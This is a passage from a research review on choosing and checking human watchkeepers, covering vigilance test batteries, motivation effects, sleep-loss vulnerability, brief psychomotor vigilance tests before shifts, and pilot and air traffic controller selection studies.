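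Some psychologists are more hopeful about general ability. Burgoyne (2025) argues that attention control, the capacity to hold to a goal despite interference, contributes to most deliberate mental work. Joseph Coyne and colleagues found that scores on attention control tests, each under three minutes long, correlate with the grades of Navy air traffic control students. Such tests may well help identify people who will learn a complex job quickly. But grades in a demanding course are poor evidence of how vigilant someone will be in the third hour of a quiet shift, and the tests end before a vigilance decrement has much time to appear.

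### A short sample of the work

If performance on similar tasks is the best guide, employers could have applicants do a small piece of the work, which personnel psychologists call a work sample. Real watches are too long to use as tests, but researchers have found that performance declines within about ten minutes when signals are faint or masked and events come fast. A short, difficult task might therefore replace a long, easy one as a test. Researchers have combined such tasks with ability tests and measures of how people respond to the strain.

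Matthews, Warm and Washburn (2005), in *Diagnostic Methods for Predicting Performance Impairment During a Sustained Attention Task*, tested 187 psychology students for the US Army to see which measures predicted vigilance on a later task. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their mood and motivation and gave a saliva sample to measure the stress hormone cortisol. The researchers then used ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow to each side of the brain while participants looked at a blank screen. Participants next did three demanding two-minute tasks: judging line lengths, holding items in memory and tracking a moving target. The researchers recorded how much this blood flow sped up during the tasks, then repeated the questionnaire and took more saliva. Finally, participants spent 40 minutes watching a display resembling air traffic control.

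The most useful measure was task engagement, a combination of energy, motivation and concentration. Engagement after the short tasks correlated .21 with detection in the first ten minutes of the watch and .29 in the last ten. The questionnaire participants completed before the short tasks predicted very little, which suggests that the relevant differences emerge only during a demanding task. A larger rise in blood flow was also associated with better detection, but the correlations for the last ten minutes were only .20 for the left side of the brain and .16 for the right. People with a stronger cortisol response detected slightly more signals late in the watch but also raised more false alarms, so they may have just been more willing to report signals.

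Sex and time of day explained 7 percent of the variance, and blood flow, cortisol and the questionnaire together added 12 percentage points. The analysis included only 140 participants, largely because the ultrasound signal dropped out in the others. A standard adjustment for fitting eight predictors to 140 people reduces the total variance explained from 18 percent to about 13. When all eight predictors were included, only time of day and engagement made significant contributions of their own, so an employer would gain little from measuring blood flow with ultrasound.

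Newer physiological measures have similar weaknesses. A 2026 review, *Mapping Executive Function Performance Based on Resting-State EEG in Healthy Individuals*, reports evidence that electrical brain activity at rest predicts both average performance on a long version of the SART and how much people's performance varies. But the predictive features differ from one vigilance task to another, and the relationships may vanish on brief tasks that nearly everyone does well. In a 2026 study, *Task‐Related Neurotransmitter Dynamics in the Visual Cortex*, changes in the level of a neurotransmitter in the visual cortex correlated .59 with accuracy on a vigilance task. The reported p-value implies only about a dozen participants, and the correlation was no longer significant when the researchers left out any one of them.

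### The battlefield battery

Another Army-funded project made the most thorough attempt to build a selection test for vigilance. Weldon and Shingledecker (2009) described it as a product called Vigilant Warrior, and *Predicting battlefield vigilance* (Matthews, Warm and colleagues, 2014) gave a scientific account. Both report the same experiment on 462 people, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

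Its designers first ran a pilot study on 210 students, which is probably the source of the results Shaw and colleagues published. The students took personality and ability tests and then a 12-minute vigilance task. Pairs of letters made up of D, O and a backward D flashed against a masking background. The signal was any matching pair in the simultaneous version, and only a pair of Os in the successive version. None of the four personality factors correlated significantly with detection. A reasoning test using sets of letters correlated about .27 with detection on both versions, and engagement after the task correlated .46 and .40. Students who coped by avoiding the task did worse, with correlations of −.43 and −.30. The designers used these results to cut the battery to 45 minutes.

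In the main experiment, participants completed the shortened battery and then spent an hour watching a map on which columns of military vehicles moved. Once a second, a tank's two gun barrels appeared for a twentieth of a second. In the simultaneous version, participants had to report when the barrels differed in length. In the successive versions, they had to report when both barrels were longer than normal. One successive version gave cues about upcoming signals, and another added spoken questions about where vehicles were. The performance measure was sensitivity, d′, averaged over the hour.

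The table gives the percentage of variance in sensitivity that each group of measures added when Weldon and Shingledecker entered them in order.

| Measure, in order of entry | Simultaneous version (110 people) | Three successive versions (352 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Which version the person did | not applicable | 10.4 |
| Ability tests | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| 12-minute vigilance task | 19.8 | 12.0 |
| Engagement after that task | 4.3 | 1.1 |
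| Total | 32.6 | 38.5 |

The 10.4 points for the version of the task reflect differences in difficulty between versions, which don't help in choosing between applicants. The battery accounted for about 28 points on the successive tasks and 33 on the simultaneous one. The ability tests were entered first, so their contribution includes any explained variance they shared with the short vigilance task. Matthews and colleagues analysed the versions separately and estimated that the battery explained between 24 and 44 percent of the variance (correlations of .49 to .66), compared with less than 10 percent for standard psychological tests.

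That is a large improvement on single predictors, but it still leaves much unknown about any one person. At the simultaneous version's correlation of .57, the spread in an applicant's likely performance is still 82 percent as wide as it would be if the employer knew nothing about them. Measurement error within the session does not explain the shortfall, because the short task and the hour-long one had reliabilities of .95 and .97, so the error reduced the correlation between them by only about 4 percent. The participants differed consistently throughout the hour in ways the battery did not capture.

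Neither publication reports a cross-validation. Weldon and Shingledecker fitted and tested their equations on the same participants, and they chose engagement because it was the strongest of the stress, coping and workload measures in those data. Even so, overfitting is probably a minor problem, because the standard adjustment lowers the figure from 33 percent to 30 for the simultaneous version and barely changes it for the successive versions.

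The similarity between the test and the criterion matters more. Both required people to judge pairs of small shapes that flashed in rapid succession, and participants did one soon after the other, so someone who was tired or unwell that day would have done badly on both. Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017) also tested 204 people on two days several months apart, and 96 of them had a cold the second time. The colds reduced both engagement and hit rates, and in the best-fitting statistical model the loss of engagement accounted for the whole effect on hit rates. A candidate with a cold would therefore score worse on both the task and the engagement questionnaire.

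These passing influences stop helping the prediction when the test and the job are months apart. If people's lasting levels on the two correlate .60, and each measure has a reliability of .75 over that interval, the test would correlate .45 with job performance and account for 20 percent of the variance. Even this holds only if the job resembles the test as closely as the tank display did.

Nobody appears to have published evidence from real watchkeeping jobs. Weldon and Shingledecker wrote in 2009 that Vigilant Warrior was undergoing extensive field testing in military settings, but the results are not in the open literature. Tests built for airport baggage screening are closer to a particular job because they use images from that job.

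The closest recent evidence from soldiers concerns a skill other than vigilance. Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025), in *Examining cognition in action*, gave the SART to 356 active-duty US infantry and other soldiers. In a separate session the same week, the soldiers carried synthetic rifles through a simulated drill and had to decide whether to shoot. Those who were more accurate on the SART did better in the drill. The result held at two bases, in one group that took the test online and another that took it under supervision. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among students tested in a single sitting. But both the test and the drill require people to hold back a response at the right moment, and the drill does not involve a long wait for a rare event.

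### Best effort and everyday effort

Personnel psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which is how well people do when they know they are being assessed and try hard for a short time, and typical performance, which is how well they do from day to day. A selection test measures maximum performance. For many jobs the two may be close enough, but motivation affects vigilance so strongly that the gap could be wide.

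The experiments in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* tested how much reward improves performance on the gradCPT, the test with cities and mountains. In one, 18 people took the test first with no money at stake, then again with $18 that they would lose entirely if they made a mistake on one specially marked mountain, which they believed could appear at any moment. Average sensitivity rose from 2.87 to 3.76. The standard deviation between people in the unrewarded session was .85, so a gain of that size would move an average participant above about 85 percent of the group. Practice may explain about a third of the gain, because another group that faced the large loss twice improved by .31 the second time.

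Without money at stake, sensitivity fell by about .1 a minute over the ten minutes analysed, but with the $18 it did not fall measurably. Accuracy did not decline in any of the three groups that had already done the task once before they faced the large loss. Among people who faced it on their first attempt, one group declined as usual and another did not, so some experience of the task seems to help.

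With small, steady payments, by contrast, participants who lost 25 cents for each mistake performed better overall than unpaid participants, but their performance declined just as fast. The researchers' explanation is that there is less left to win or lose as such a session goes on, so daydreaming becomes relatively more attractive, whereas a single large stake keeps its full value until the end.

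An applicant is in much the same position as the participants with $18 at risk, because the job offer is all or nothing and remains at stake until the test ends. A ten-minute selection test could therefore miss a decline in vigilance that would appear on an ordinary shift, when a worker's pay rarely depends on the next signal. A longer test may be harder to pass by effort alone, since it is uncertain whether a reward can prevent the decline for an hour or more.

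If the prospect of a job improved everyone's performance equally, applicants would still be ranked correctly, but their scores would be too high, which would matter more for certification than for hiring. The ranking would suffer if some people improved much more than others. The reward experiments compared averages, so they don't show whether this happens, but people certainly differ in motivation when little is at stake. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students took a ten-minute SART online for course credit. They rated their motivation from 1 to 9, with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Among students one standard deviation more motivated than average, the variability of response times grew about a third less. Motivation had no significant effect on the decline in accuracy. The students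 gave their ratings after the test, so some may have called themselves unmotivated because they had noticed their attention slipping.

The correlations in the battlefield battery and similar laboratory studies may be higher than they would be among job applicants. Participants had little to gain from doing well, and some presumably tried harder than others on both the short task and the long one. Part of the correlation between the two tasks may therefore reflect differences in effort. Nearly all job applicants try on a test, so these differences would disappear from their scores but still affect their performance on the job.

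Questionnaires on engagement and coping have a further drawback in hiring, because applicants can easily claim to have been absorbed in the task and, unlike research participants, have a reason to. Engagement added only 1 to 4 points once the ability tests and the short vigilance task were in the equation, so employers could leave it out with little loss of predictive power.

Applicants can also practise. Coyne (2025) advises developers of selection tests to assume that applicants have practised, and to check whether this changes what a test measures and how well it predicts performance. Practising a vigilance test could make the targets easier to distinguish, so that the test measures little besides patience, or it could teach applicants how long they need to hold out. Either way, a correlation found in people new to the task is weak evidence about people who have rehearsed it for a week.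 The employer needs to compare real applicants' scores with their detection rates on ordinary shifts months after hiring.

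## Sleep loss and testing fitness before a shift

An overseer's fitness for a shift depends heavily on when they last slept and on the time of day. It also depends on how badly sleep loss affects them, which varies widely between people.

### Hours awake and time of day

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, explain alertness as roughly the pressure to stay awake minus the pressure to sleep. The pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock produces the pressure to stay awake, which is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning. Both pressures rise during the day, so alertness stays fairly steady. At night the pressure to stay awake falls while the pressure to sleep is still growing. A night worker who sleeps well during the day before a shift can keep the pressure to sleep down,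 but will still be on watch when the pressure to stay awake is weakest.

The psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) measures how sleep loss affects sustained attention. In the standard version, a person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a key as fast as possible whenever a millisecond counter starts running, after irregular waits of two to ten seconds. Researchers usually count a response of 500 milliseconds or more as a lapse. They also count false starts, which are presses before the counter appears, and average the speed of responses (one divided by the reaction time). Signals come about every six seconds, so the PVT tests whether someone can stay responsive but not whether they would notice a rare failure.

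In one experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, 13 men stayed awake for 88 hours and took the PVT every two hours. They had few lapses on the first day, but lapses increased with each day awake and were always more frequent at night. In a comparison group, a two-hour nap every 12 hours greatly slowed this decline, but people performed badly just after waking, especially at night. A supervisor who lets staff nap during a night shift therefore needs to give them time to wake up before they go back on watch.

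Short nights have a similar effect over a longer period. Another 34 adults spent two weeks with four, six or eight hours in bed each night. Lapses remained rare in the eight-hour group but kept increasing in the other two. By the end, the four-hour group lapsed almost as often during the day as people in the 88-hour experiment. Neither short-sleep group had fully recovered after two eight-hour nights, so a good night's sleep before a shift doesn't guarantee that a worker is fit.

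### Vulnerability to sleep loss

People differ widely around these averages. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* reports lapses in 160 young adults between 16 and 24 hours after their usual waking time. The worst quarter averaged 31 to 53 lapses per test, compared with fewer than 14 for the best quarter.

Such differences could be temporary, since some participants may have arrived short of sleep. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* gives three conditions for calling them a trait. They must be statistically significant, recur when the same people lose sleep again, and persist when researchers deliberately change the circumstances.

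An experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2004 and summarised by Van Dongen and Dinges, met all three. Nineteen young adults provided PVT results from two 36-hour periods awake, two to four weeks apart. They took a 20-minute PVT every two hours during each period. For a week beforehand, they spent 12 hours a day in bed so that nobody started short of sleep. The ICC was .675 for PVT lapses and ranged from .78 to .92 for the other tasks and for ratings of sleepiness, mood and effort.

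The participants stayed awake for 36 hours a third time, after a week with only six hours a day in bed. They slept about four hours a night less that week than before the other two sessions. The shorter sleep had little effect on their lapses compared with the differences between people.

The same people tend to be vulnerable whether they lose sleep all at once or gradually. In *Trait-like vulnerability to total and partial sleep loss*, Rupp, Wesensten and Balkin (2012) kept 19 adults awake for 63 hours and, two to four weeks earlier or later, limited them to three hours in bed for seven nights. Lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) on the last day of each had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .89. Erika Yamazaki and Namni Goel later compared total and partial sleep loss in 83 people and found ICCs of .78 to .91.

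Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, extended the interval to years. Twenty-three adults twice stayed awake for 36 hours, 27 to 2,091 days apart (median 210 days). Another 24 twice had five nights with four hours in bed, a median of about two years apart. They report ICCs of .82 to .95 for total sleep loss and .72 to .92 for restricted sleep.

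These figures are higher than an employer could expect, for two reasons. First, they describe the reliability of a person's average over both occasions, not of a single score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average-of-two ICC of R corresponds to a single-occasion ICC of R / (2 − R). Second, they describe people's scores while short of sleep, and someone who is slow when rested will usually be slow when tired too. The change from a person's rested score isolates the effect of sleep loss. The table gives the published ICCs for the PVT and the single-occasion values they imply.

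| PVT score and type of sleep loss | Published ICC (average of two occasions) | ICC for one occasion | ICC for the change from rested, one occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses and errors, 36 hours awake | .82 | .69 | .63 |
| Response speed, 36 hours awake | .89 | .79 | .18 |
| Lapses and errors, five short nights | .83 | .70 | .56 |
| Response speed, five short nights | .92 | .86 | .50 |

The ICC of .69 for lapses after a night without sleep is very close to the .675 from the 2004 experiment, and the two remain close after adjusting for rested performance (.63 here and .61 in 2004). The evidence that response to sleep loss is a trait is therefore good for lapses, which are rare in most rested people and so mainly reflect the sleep loss. Response speed looks more stable than lapses, but little consistency remains for a single night awake once the rested score is subtracted. People kept their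 general quickness from one occasion to the next, but how much they slowed down varied.

### Different tasks and different scores

Someone who stays responsive without sleep may still think badly. In the 2004 experiment, participants ranked differently on the PVT than on arithmetic, coding and word-detection tasks. The scores fell into three largely separate groups: self-ratings, performance on the thinking tasks, and performance on the PVT.

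Dennis and colleagues found that lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) correlated only .34 with performance on a symbol-matching task after a night without sleep, but .76 after five nights of short sleep. With around 20 people in each analysis, neither figure is precise. Even if a PVT result shows that a tired person would respond promptly to an alarm, it is an uncertain guide to how well they can judge whether a block of code is correct.

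The choice of score also affects who counts as vulnerable. In *Concordance of multiple methods to define resiliency and vulnerability to sleep loss*, Yamazaki, Casale and colleagues had 41 adults take the PVT over five nights of short sleep and a night without sleep. They sorted people by their average score during the short nights, by the change from their rested score, and by how much their scores varied. For lapses, the three methods identified similar groups of people. For response speed, agreement between methods ranged from moderate to none, as one would expect if the change in speed is mostly noise.

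The cut-off between vulnerable and resilient is arbitrary too. Dennis and colleagues describe a third of healthy adults as badly affected by even moderate sleep loss, a third as moderately affected and a third as hardly affected. But *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* (Casale and Goel, 2021) reports that performance during sleep loss usually follows a bell curve, which researchers have divided into halves, thirds or quarters. Most people score near the middle, where a small change in score can move them from one group to another.

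### Finding vulnerable people in advance

Giving people the PVT when they are rested would be the cheapest way to identify those who cope badly without sleep. In the 2004 experiment, performance during the first 12 hours awake correlated .486 with performance over the next 24 hours, explaining just under a quarter of the variance. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about one in three people in the better half when rested would fall into the worse half without sleep.

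People's vigilance scores when rested may predict how they cope with a first week of short sleep better than with a second. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* (Lo, Ang and colleagues, 2022) reports on 57 adolescents who had either five or six and a half hours in bed on school nights, and nine hours on two weekend nights. Those who had more lapses when rested deteriorated faster in the first week, but the rate of deterioration increased more from the first week to the second among those who had fewer. Part of this reversal may be arithmetic, because the increase is the second week's rate minus the first's, so a higher first-week rate makes it smaller. In the five-hour group, lapses built up more than twice as fast in the second week as in the first, despite the weekend's sleep.

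Other predictors are weaker or less consistent. None of 21 personality and stress scores predicted PVT lapses in the 2004 experiment, although its sample was too small to detect a modest relationship. *Sleep loss suicidal ideation* describes two sleep-deprivation studies in which PVT performance fell more in extraverts than in introverts.

Genes affect how vulnerable people are to sleep loss, but no genetic test for this vulnerability is likely soon. Casale and Goel cite a twin study in which differences between pairs accounted for 56 percent of the variance in vulnerability among identical twins and 15 percent among fraternal twins. Results for particular genes conflict. Several studies found that people with one form of the body-clock gene *PER3* did worse without sleep, but the twin study found no such effect. Studies also disagree about which version of *COMT*, a gene that affects dopamine,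 is linked to worse attention.

An employer could instead keep applicants awake overnight and measure their performance directly, but this would be expensive and one night would give only a rough estimate. In the 2004 experiment, lapses had a variance of 286 between people and 138 within the same person from one occasion to the next. The standard error for a single occasion is the square root of 138, or about 12 lapses. An applicant who averaged 30 lapses per test could therefore have a true level anywhere from 7 to 53, which covers most of the range between resilient and vulnerable people. Averaging over two sleepless nights would raise the reliability from .675 for one night to about .81.

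The researchers also controlled light, food, caffeine and sleep in ways few employers could, and they told participants not to drive during the week of short nights. Deprivation testing might make sense for a small crew that cannot avoid working through sleepless nights, such as a military unit. If an employer can arrange shifts so that nobody has to keep watch after a night awake, doing so protects both resilient and vulnerable staff and doesn't depend on classifying anyone correctly.

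### A three-minute test before work

A fitness-for-duty test has to be short. *Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT-B)* (Basner, Mollicone and Dinges, 2011) presents a shorter PVT because many workplaces consider the ten-minute test impractical. The usual brief version lasts three minutes and counts responses slower than 355 milliseconds as lapses.

A three-minute test ends before most lapses appear, because they become more frequent as the test goes on. A sleepy person produces more than twice as many in 20 minutes as in ten. The lower threshold for a lapse partly compensates by counting smaller delays. In a German Aerospace Center study, *Reliability and validity of a 3-min psychomotor vigilance task*, response speeds on the short and standard versions correlated .72 to .89. The three-minute test detected the effects of both sleep loss and alcohol, and its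 scores correlated robustly with three of four aviation-related tasks. Correlations with a transport task were lower.

In 2011, Mathias Basner and Joshua Rubinstein studied simulated luggage screening, a task closer to a monitoring job. They kept volunteers awake overnight and found that a three-minute psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) predicted the decline in their screening performance. The volunteers were not professional screeners. A night without sleep also makes nearly everyone worse at both tasks, which produces a correlation that may be much weaker on an ordinary morning, when most staff have slept.

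The largest workplace trial took place at an American air ambulance company. *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 95,493 three-minute tests that pilots, nurses, paramedics, mechanics and control-centre staff took on an iPad at the start and end of shifts and after night flights. Five of the nine researchers work for Pulsar Informatics, which supplies the test, and the other four for the ambulance company.

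Crew members failed if they made 12 or more errors, counting both lapses and false starts. Mollicone and colleagues chose this cut-off because fit adults would rarely reach it in normal working conditions. They note that 8 to 11 errors are typical of people who are on night duty, have been awake for more than 16 hours, or have a blood alcohol level of 0.04 percent. The FAA bars pilots from flying at that alcohol level, so the cut-off passes people whose responses are about as impaired as those of a pilot barred from flying.

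Overall, crew members failed 2.1 percent of the tests. The table shows the results at the start of shifts, when crew members also reported how much they had slept in the previous 24 hours.

| Reported sleep | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 951 | 43 | 4.5% |
| 4 to 7 hours | 26,323 | 622 | 2.4% |
| 7 to 9 hours | 27,340 | 414 | 1.5% |
| Over 9 hours | 2,333 | 54 | 2.3% |

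People who had slept under four hours failed three times as often as those who had slept seven to nine. Mollicone and colleagues take this as evidence that the test and its cut-off are valid. But the result is a weak indicator of recent sleep. More than 95 percent of the people who had slept under four hours passed, and 37 percent of the failures came from people who reported seven to nine hours. Some of the short sleepers may have been resilient, and some of the long sleepers may have been recovering from earlier sleep loss. The researchers compared the scores only with sleep, job and timing, not with how well each person worked afterwards, so they could not tell which passes and failures were correct.

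The researchers may also have removed tests from some of the sleepiest crew when they cleaned the data. They excluded 3.1 percent of tests as faulty, including those with no responses or an average reaction time above one second. Either an unattended iPad or a person falling asleep would produce such a record. If all the excluded tests were genuine failures, the failure rate would more than double.

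Crew members' first two tests also had to be left out because 10.6 percent of those tests were failures. Practice hardly affects PVT scores in the laboratory, but a new employee evidently needs a few trial runs before a result should count.

### The choice of baseline

The air ambulance company applied the same cut-off to everyone. Pilots failed 0.8 percent of their tests and control-centre staff failed 4.2 percent. Different schedules may explain much of the gap, but a common cut-off also penalises people who are always slow. Someone who normally makes nine errors would fail after making three more, while someone who normally makes one could make eight more and still pass.

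Comparing workers with their own rested scores avoids this, provided the baseline is accurate. Suppose a rested worker's scores vary from day to day with a standard deviation of s. The difference between today's score and the average of n earlier tests then has a standard deviation of s × √(1 + 1/n). Assuming scores are normally distributed, a supervisor who wants to limit false failures to 2 percent would have to ignore drops smaller than 2.9s with one baseline test, but could act on a drop of 2.15s with ten. The baseline tests have to be taken on days when the worker is rested, at about the same time of day as the later tests. Workers can also make later tests easier to pass by deliberately responding slowly during the baseline period.

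The consequences of failing are likely to affect how people take the test. During the period Mollicone and colleagues analysed, crew members saw their results and decided for themselves whether to stand down. The company planned later to replace people who failed or to take their base out of service for an hour or more so that they could rest. It considered this disruption acceptable at two failures per hundred shifts. But if failing can close a base, crews have a strong reason to rouse themselves for the three-minute test, and results from a period when failing had few consequences can't show how many tired people would still pass.

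Testing at the start of a shift also misses people who tire later. The failure rate was 2.0 percent at the start of shifts, 2.1 percent at the end and 3.7 percent in between. The mid-shift tests followed night flights, and more than a third of them took place between midnight and 6 a.m., so their failure rate reflects the time of day as well as the work.

### Self-rated sleepiness and fatigue models

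Asking people how sleepy they feel takes seconds, and their ratings rise with sleep loss. In Dennis and colleagues' study, every participant felt sleepier on average after the nights awake than when rested. But the people who felt sleepiest were not reliably the ones who performed worst. Sleepiness ratings correlated .29 with PVT lapses after a night awake and .27 after five short nights. The samples were so small that both figures are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one, but Casale and Goel cite numerous other studies that also found no relationship between how much sleep loss affected people's test performance and how much it affected their self-ratings.

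Self-rating therefore works better for letting staff withdraw than for clearing them for duty. A supervisor has reason to act when a worker reports feeling too tired to continue, and the air ambulance company already let crew members stand down without penalty. A report of feeling fine is much less reassuring, and the worker may also be thinking about colleagues who would have to cover the shift.

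Fatigue models predict alertness from work and sleep schedules, usually by calculating the two pressures that Van Dongen and Dinges describe. A manager can use a model to compare rotas before anyone works them, and it gives a prediction for every hour of the shift. Its accuracy depends on its equations, and the simplest ones don't correctly predict the effects of repeated nights of short sleep.

The model fails because it assumes that the pressure to sleep falls faster during sleep when it is higher. Suppose that pressure rises by one unit per hour awake, and that four hours of sleep reduce it to 37 percent of its starting level and eight hours to 14 percent. Someone who regularly sleeps for eight hours wakes with a pressure of about 2.5 units. If that person switches to four hours a night, the pressure on the next four mornings is 8.3, 10.4, 11.2 and 11.5 units, and it never passes 11.7.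 The model therefore predicts that people will stop getting worse within a few days, but in the two-week experiment, lapses kept increasing. Van Dongen and Dinges describe two possible corrections, one based on the total extra hours awake and the other on a gradual increase in sensitivity to sleep loss. A manager should check whether a model includes some such correction before using it to approve two weeks of short nights.

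A standard model also predicts the performance of an average person, so it is a poor guide to people at either extreme. Researchers can instead fit a model to an individual's own PVT scores. In *Can a mathematical model predict an individual's trait-like response*, Ramakrishnan, Lu and colleagues investigated whether a model fitted to someone during one kind of sleep loss could predict that person's performance during the other. The stable rankings in Rupp and colleagues' experiment make this plausible. But an employer would first need each worker's scores from a period of sleep loss, and those scores would be noisy, as in deprivation testing.

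### Monitoring during the watch

Repeating the PVT during a shift would catch people who tire later, but it would interrupt their work. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) rules it out for controllers on live duty because several minutes of undivided attention to the test would displace the vigilance it is supposed to measure. The study proposes an index of arousal from wearable sensors and uses the PVT only as a benchmark outside working hours. The air ambulance crews could take tests between flights, but someone watching a live system would need a colleague to take over.

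Sensor readings, like PVT scores, can be judged against different baselines. Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that people differ consistently, for up to 15 months, in how sleep loss affects their heart rate, blinking and eye closure. A given blink rate may indicate drowsiness in one person and be normal in another, so the device needs rested and tired readings from each wearer. A sensor validated against the PVT also shares that test's limits. A wearable that reproduced PVT scores perfectly would warn a supervisor that someone had become slow to respond to frequent signals, but not that an alert person had stopped checking the system.

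## Selecting pilots and air traffic controllers

Psychologists have studied pilot selection for about a century, and air traffic control is the only other transport job with a comparable research record. Both jobs increasingly involve supervising automation. If employers had a proven way to select people who notice rare failures, it would probably have appeared first in these two jobs.

### The stages of selection

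Airlines that select pilots carefully do so in several stages. *Best Practices in Pilot Selection* (Broach, Schroeder and Gildea, 2019), a review for the FAA, describes the process that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran for Lufthansa. According to DLR's *Aviation and Space Psychology test centre*, its psychologists carry out around 10,000 assessments of pilots and controllers a year. The table shows the results for 305 people who applied to Lufthansa to train as pilots from scratch.

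| Stage | Pass rate | Applicants left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ability tests | 36% | 110 |
| Tests of coordination | 87% | 96 |
| Group exercises and role play | 65% | 62 |
| Flight simulator | 77% | 48 |
| Interview | 73% | 35 |

Selection includes tests of attention from the start. DLR's ability tests cover memory, spatial orientation, number skills, concentration and attention, according to Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff's *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*. Broach and colleagues compared ten test batteries from around the world and found tests of "attention/vigilance" in all of them. But that category combines attention and vigilance, so a short concentration test is enough for a battery to be included in it. An applicant can pass such a test without ever doing an hour-long watch like the one in the FAA's 1980 radar study.

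The later stages assess other qualities. In the group exercises, four trained observers rate how applicants solve problems, handle a conflict and cooperate. The simulator test is a work sample. Nearly all airlines also interview applicants, but Broach and colleagues found no evidence on how reliable or valid pilot interviews are.

The medical examination rules out some applicants but does not rank the rest. Before testing begins, a US airline may reject anyone without a valid medical certificate. According to Heintz, Eißfeldt and Conzelmann (2013), the selection process for German controllers includes the examination, and a panel of aviation psychologists and working controllers makes the hiring decisions. Since the 1960s, the FAA has included a personality questionnaire in its medical examination of controllers to find applicants who may need a psychiatric assessment.

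### What the tests predict

Ability tests predict success moderately well. Broach and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis in which batteries combining mental ability and coordination tests correlated .31 with pilots' results. Correcting for the many studies that recorded only a pass or a fail raised this to .37. A later estimate for personality tests was .14. *Multiple Test Batteries as Predictors for Pilot Performance* draws on a large research base of 89 studies with 118 independent samples.

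The figures for controllers are similar. *A meta-analysis on air traffic controllers selection* combines 51 studies of 65,839 people, in which cognitive tests correlated .37 with success in training. The best predictors were number skills, processing speed, short-term memory, spatial ability, work samples and combined test scores, and vigilance was not among them.

Results for a single battery can vary widely. Broach and colleagues list four studies of DLR's tests. Correlations were between .14 and .28 in the two studies with more than 400 people, and far higher in the two with 125 or fewer. Small samples are more likely to produce inflated results, especially when researchers combine many scores, so the larger studies are more reliable.

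In most of this research, the criterion (the outcome the tests are meant to predict) is success in training. Training results are available within months for everyone who starts, and failed trainees are expensive. But success in training is weak evidence of whether someone will notice a silent failure on a quiet flight ten years later.

The FAA went further than most by measuring how well controllers do their work. Its researchers gave a new battery of eight tests to 1,029 people and compared the scores with supervisors' ratings and results on a computer exercise. The correlation was .51, or .76 after statistical corrections. In the exercise, controllers studied a traffic situation, watched it develop and chose the best response from several options. The exercise tests judgement about a problem the examiner has already pointed out, but an overseer has to spot the problem unprompted.

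Real failures are too rare to use as a criterion, though they would be more relevant. Suppose pilots catch 90 percent of unannounced failures on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between pilots, and each pilot meets one such failure in five years. Luck would largely determine who caught theirs. Even a test that ranked pilots perfectly by their true detection rates would correlate only .17 with the outcomes. A test with a more realistic correlation of .40 with true detection rates would correlate about .07 with the outcomes, and researchers would have to follow about 1,750 pilots for five years to have a good chance of detecting the relationship.

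### How selection hides a test's validity

Employers see the job performance only of the people they hire. If they hired on test scores, those people all scored well, and the small differences left between them predict little. This effect, called restriction of range, makes a useful test look weak. When an employer selects on the test itself,

correlation among those hired = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

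where ρ is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among applicants.

Suppose a test correlates .50 with performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the top 11 percent, about the share that passed all five of DLR's stages. If scores follow a bell curve, u is .42 and the correlation among those hired is only .23. An employer who saw that figure might drop a test that was working well.

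Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate ρ if they know how much applicants' scores varied. The estimate is sensitive to that variation, and this correction makes a large difference in the most relevant recent study of attention tests.

### Attention tests for US Navy trainees

In *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention control tests would improve on the tests the Navy already uses. The participants were 119 student air traffic controllers, 293 student pilots and 78 student flight officers, who mainly navigate. For controllers, the researchers compared the attention control tests with the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers mathematics and verbal skills.

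The Navy has good reason to want better predictions. Between 2014 and 2022, only 41 percent of its 3,447 student controllers finished the course without having to repeat part of it. The school drops students who have to repeat parts too many times.

Students took three attention tests of 12 to 15 minutes each:

- In the antisaccade test, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen, and the student has to look the other way in time to identify a letter.
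- In the visual arrays test, red and blue rectangles appear for a quarter of a second. The student has to remember only those of one colour and say whether one of them has since changed direction.
- In the sustained attention test, the student watches a circle for 2 to 12 seconds until a letter appears in it for an eighth of a second.

The table shows how student controllers' scores correlated with their results.

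| Test | No setbacks | Number of setbacks | Failing the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFQT | .26 | −.26 | −.22 |
| Visual arrays | .32 | −.30 | −.40 |
| Antisaccade | .18 | .01 | −.23 |
| Sustained attention | .12 | −.08 | −.09 |

Visual arrays was the only attention test that significantly predicted any of the three outcomes, and it depends on visual memory as well as attention. The test most like standing watch predicted almost nothing, but test-takers never wait more than 12 seconds for a signal.

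Together, the attention tests significantly improved predictions of who would fail the course. A statistical model using only AFQT scores classified 76.8 percent of students correctly, and adding the attention tests raised this to 82.1 percent. Only 56 students had all the necessary scores, so the gain was three more students classified correctly (46 instead of 43).

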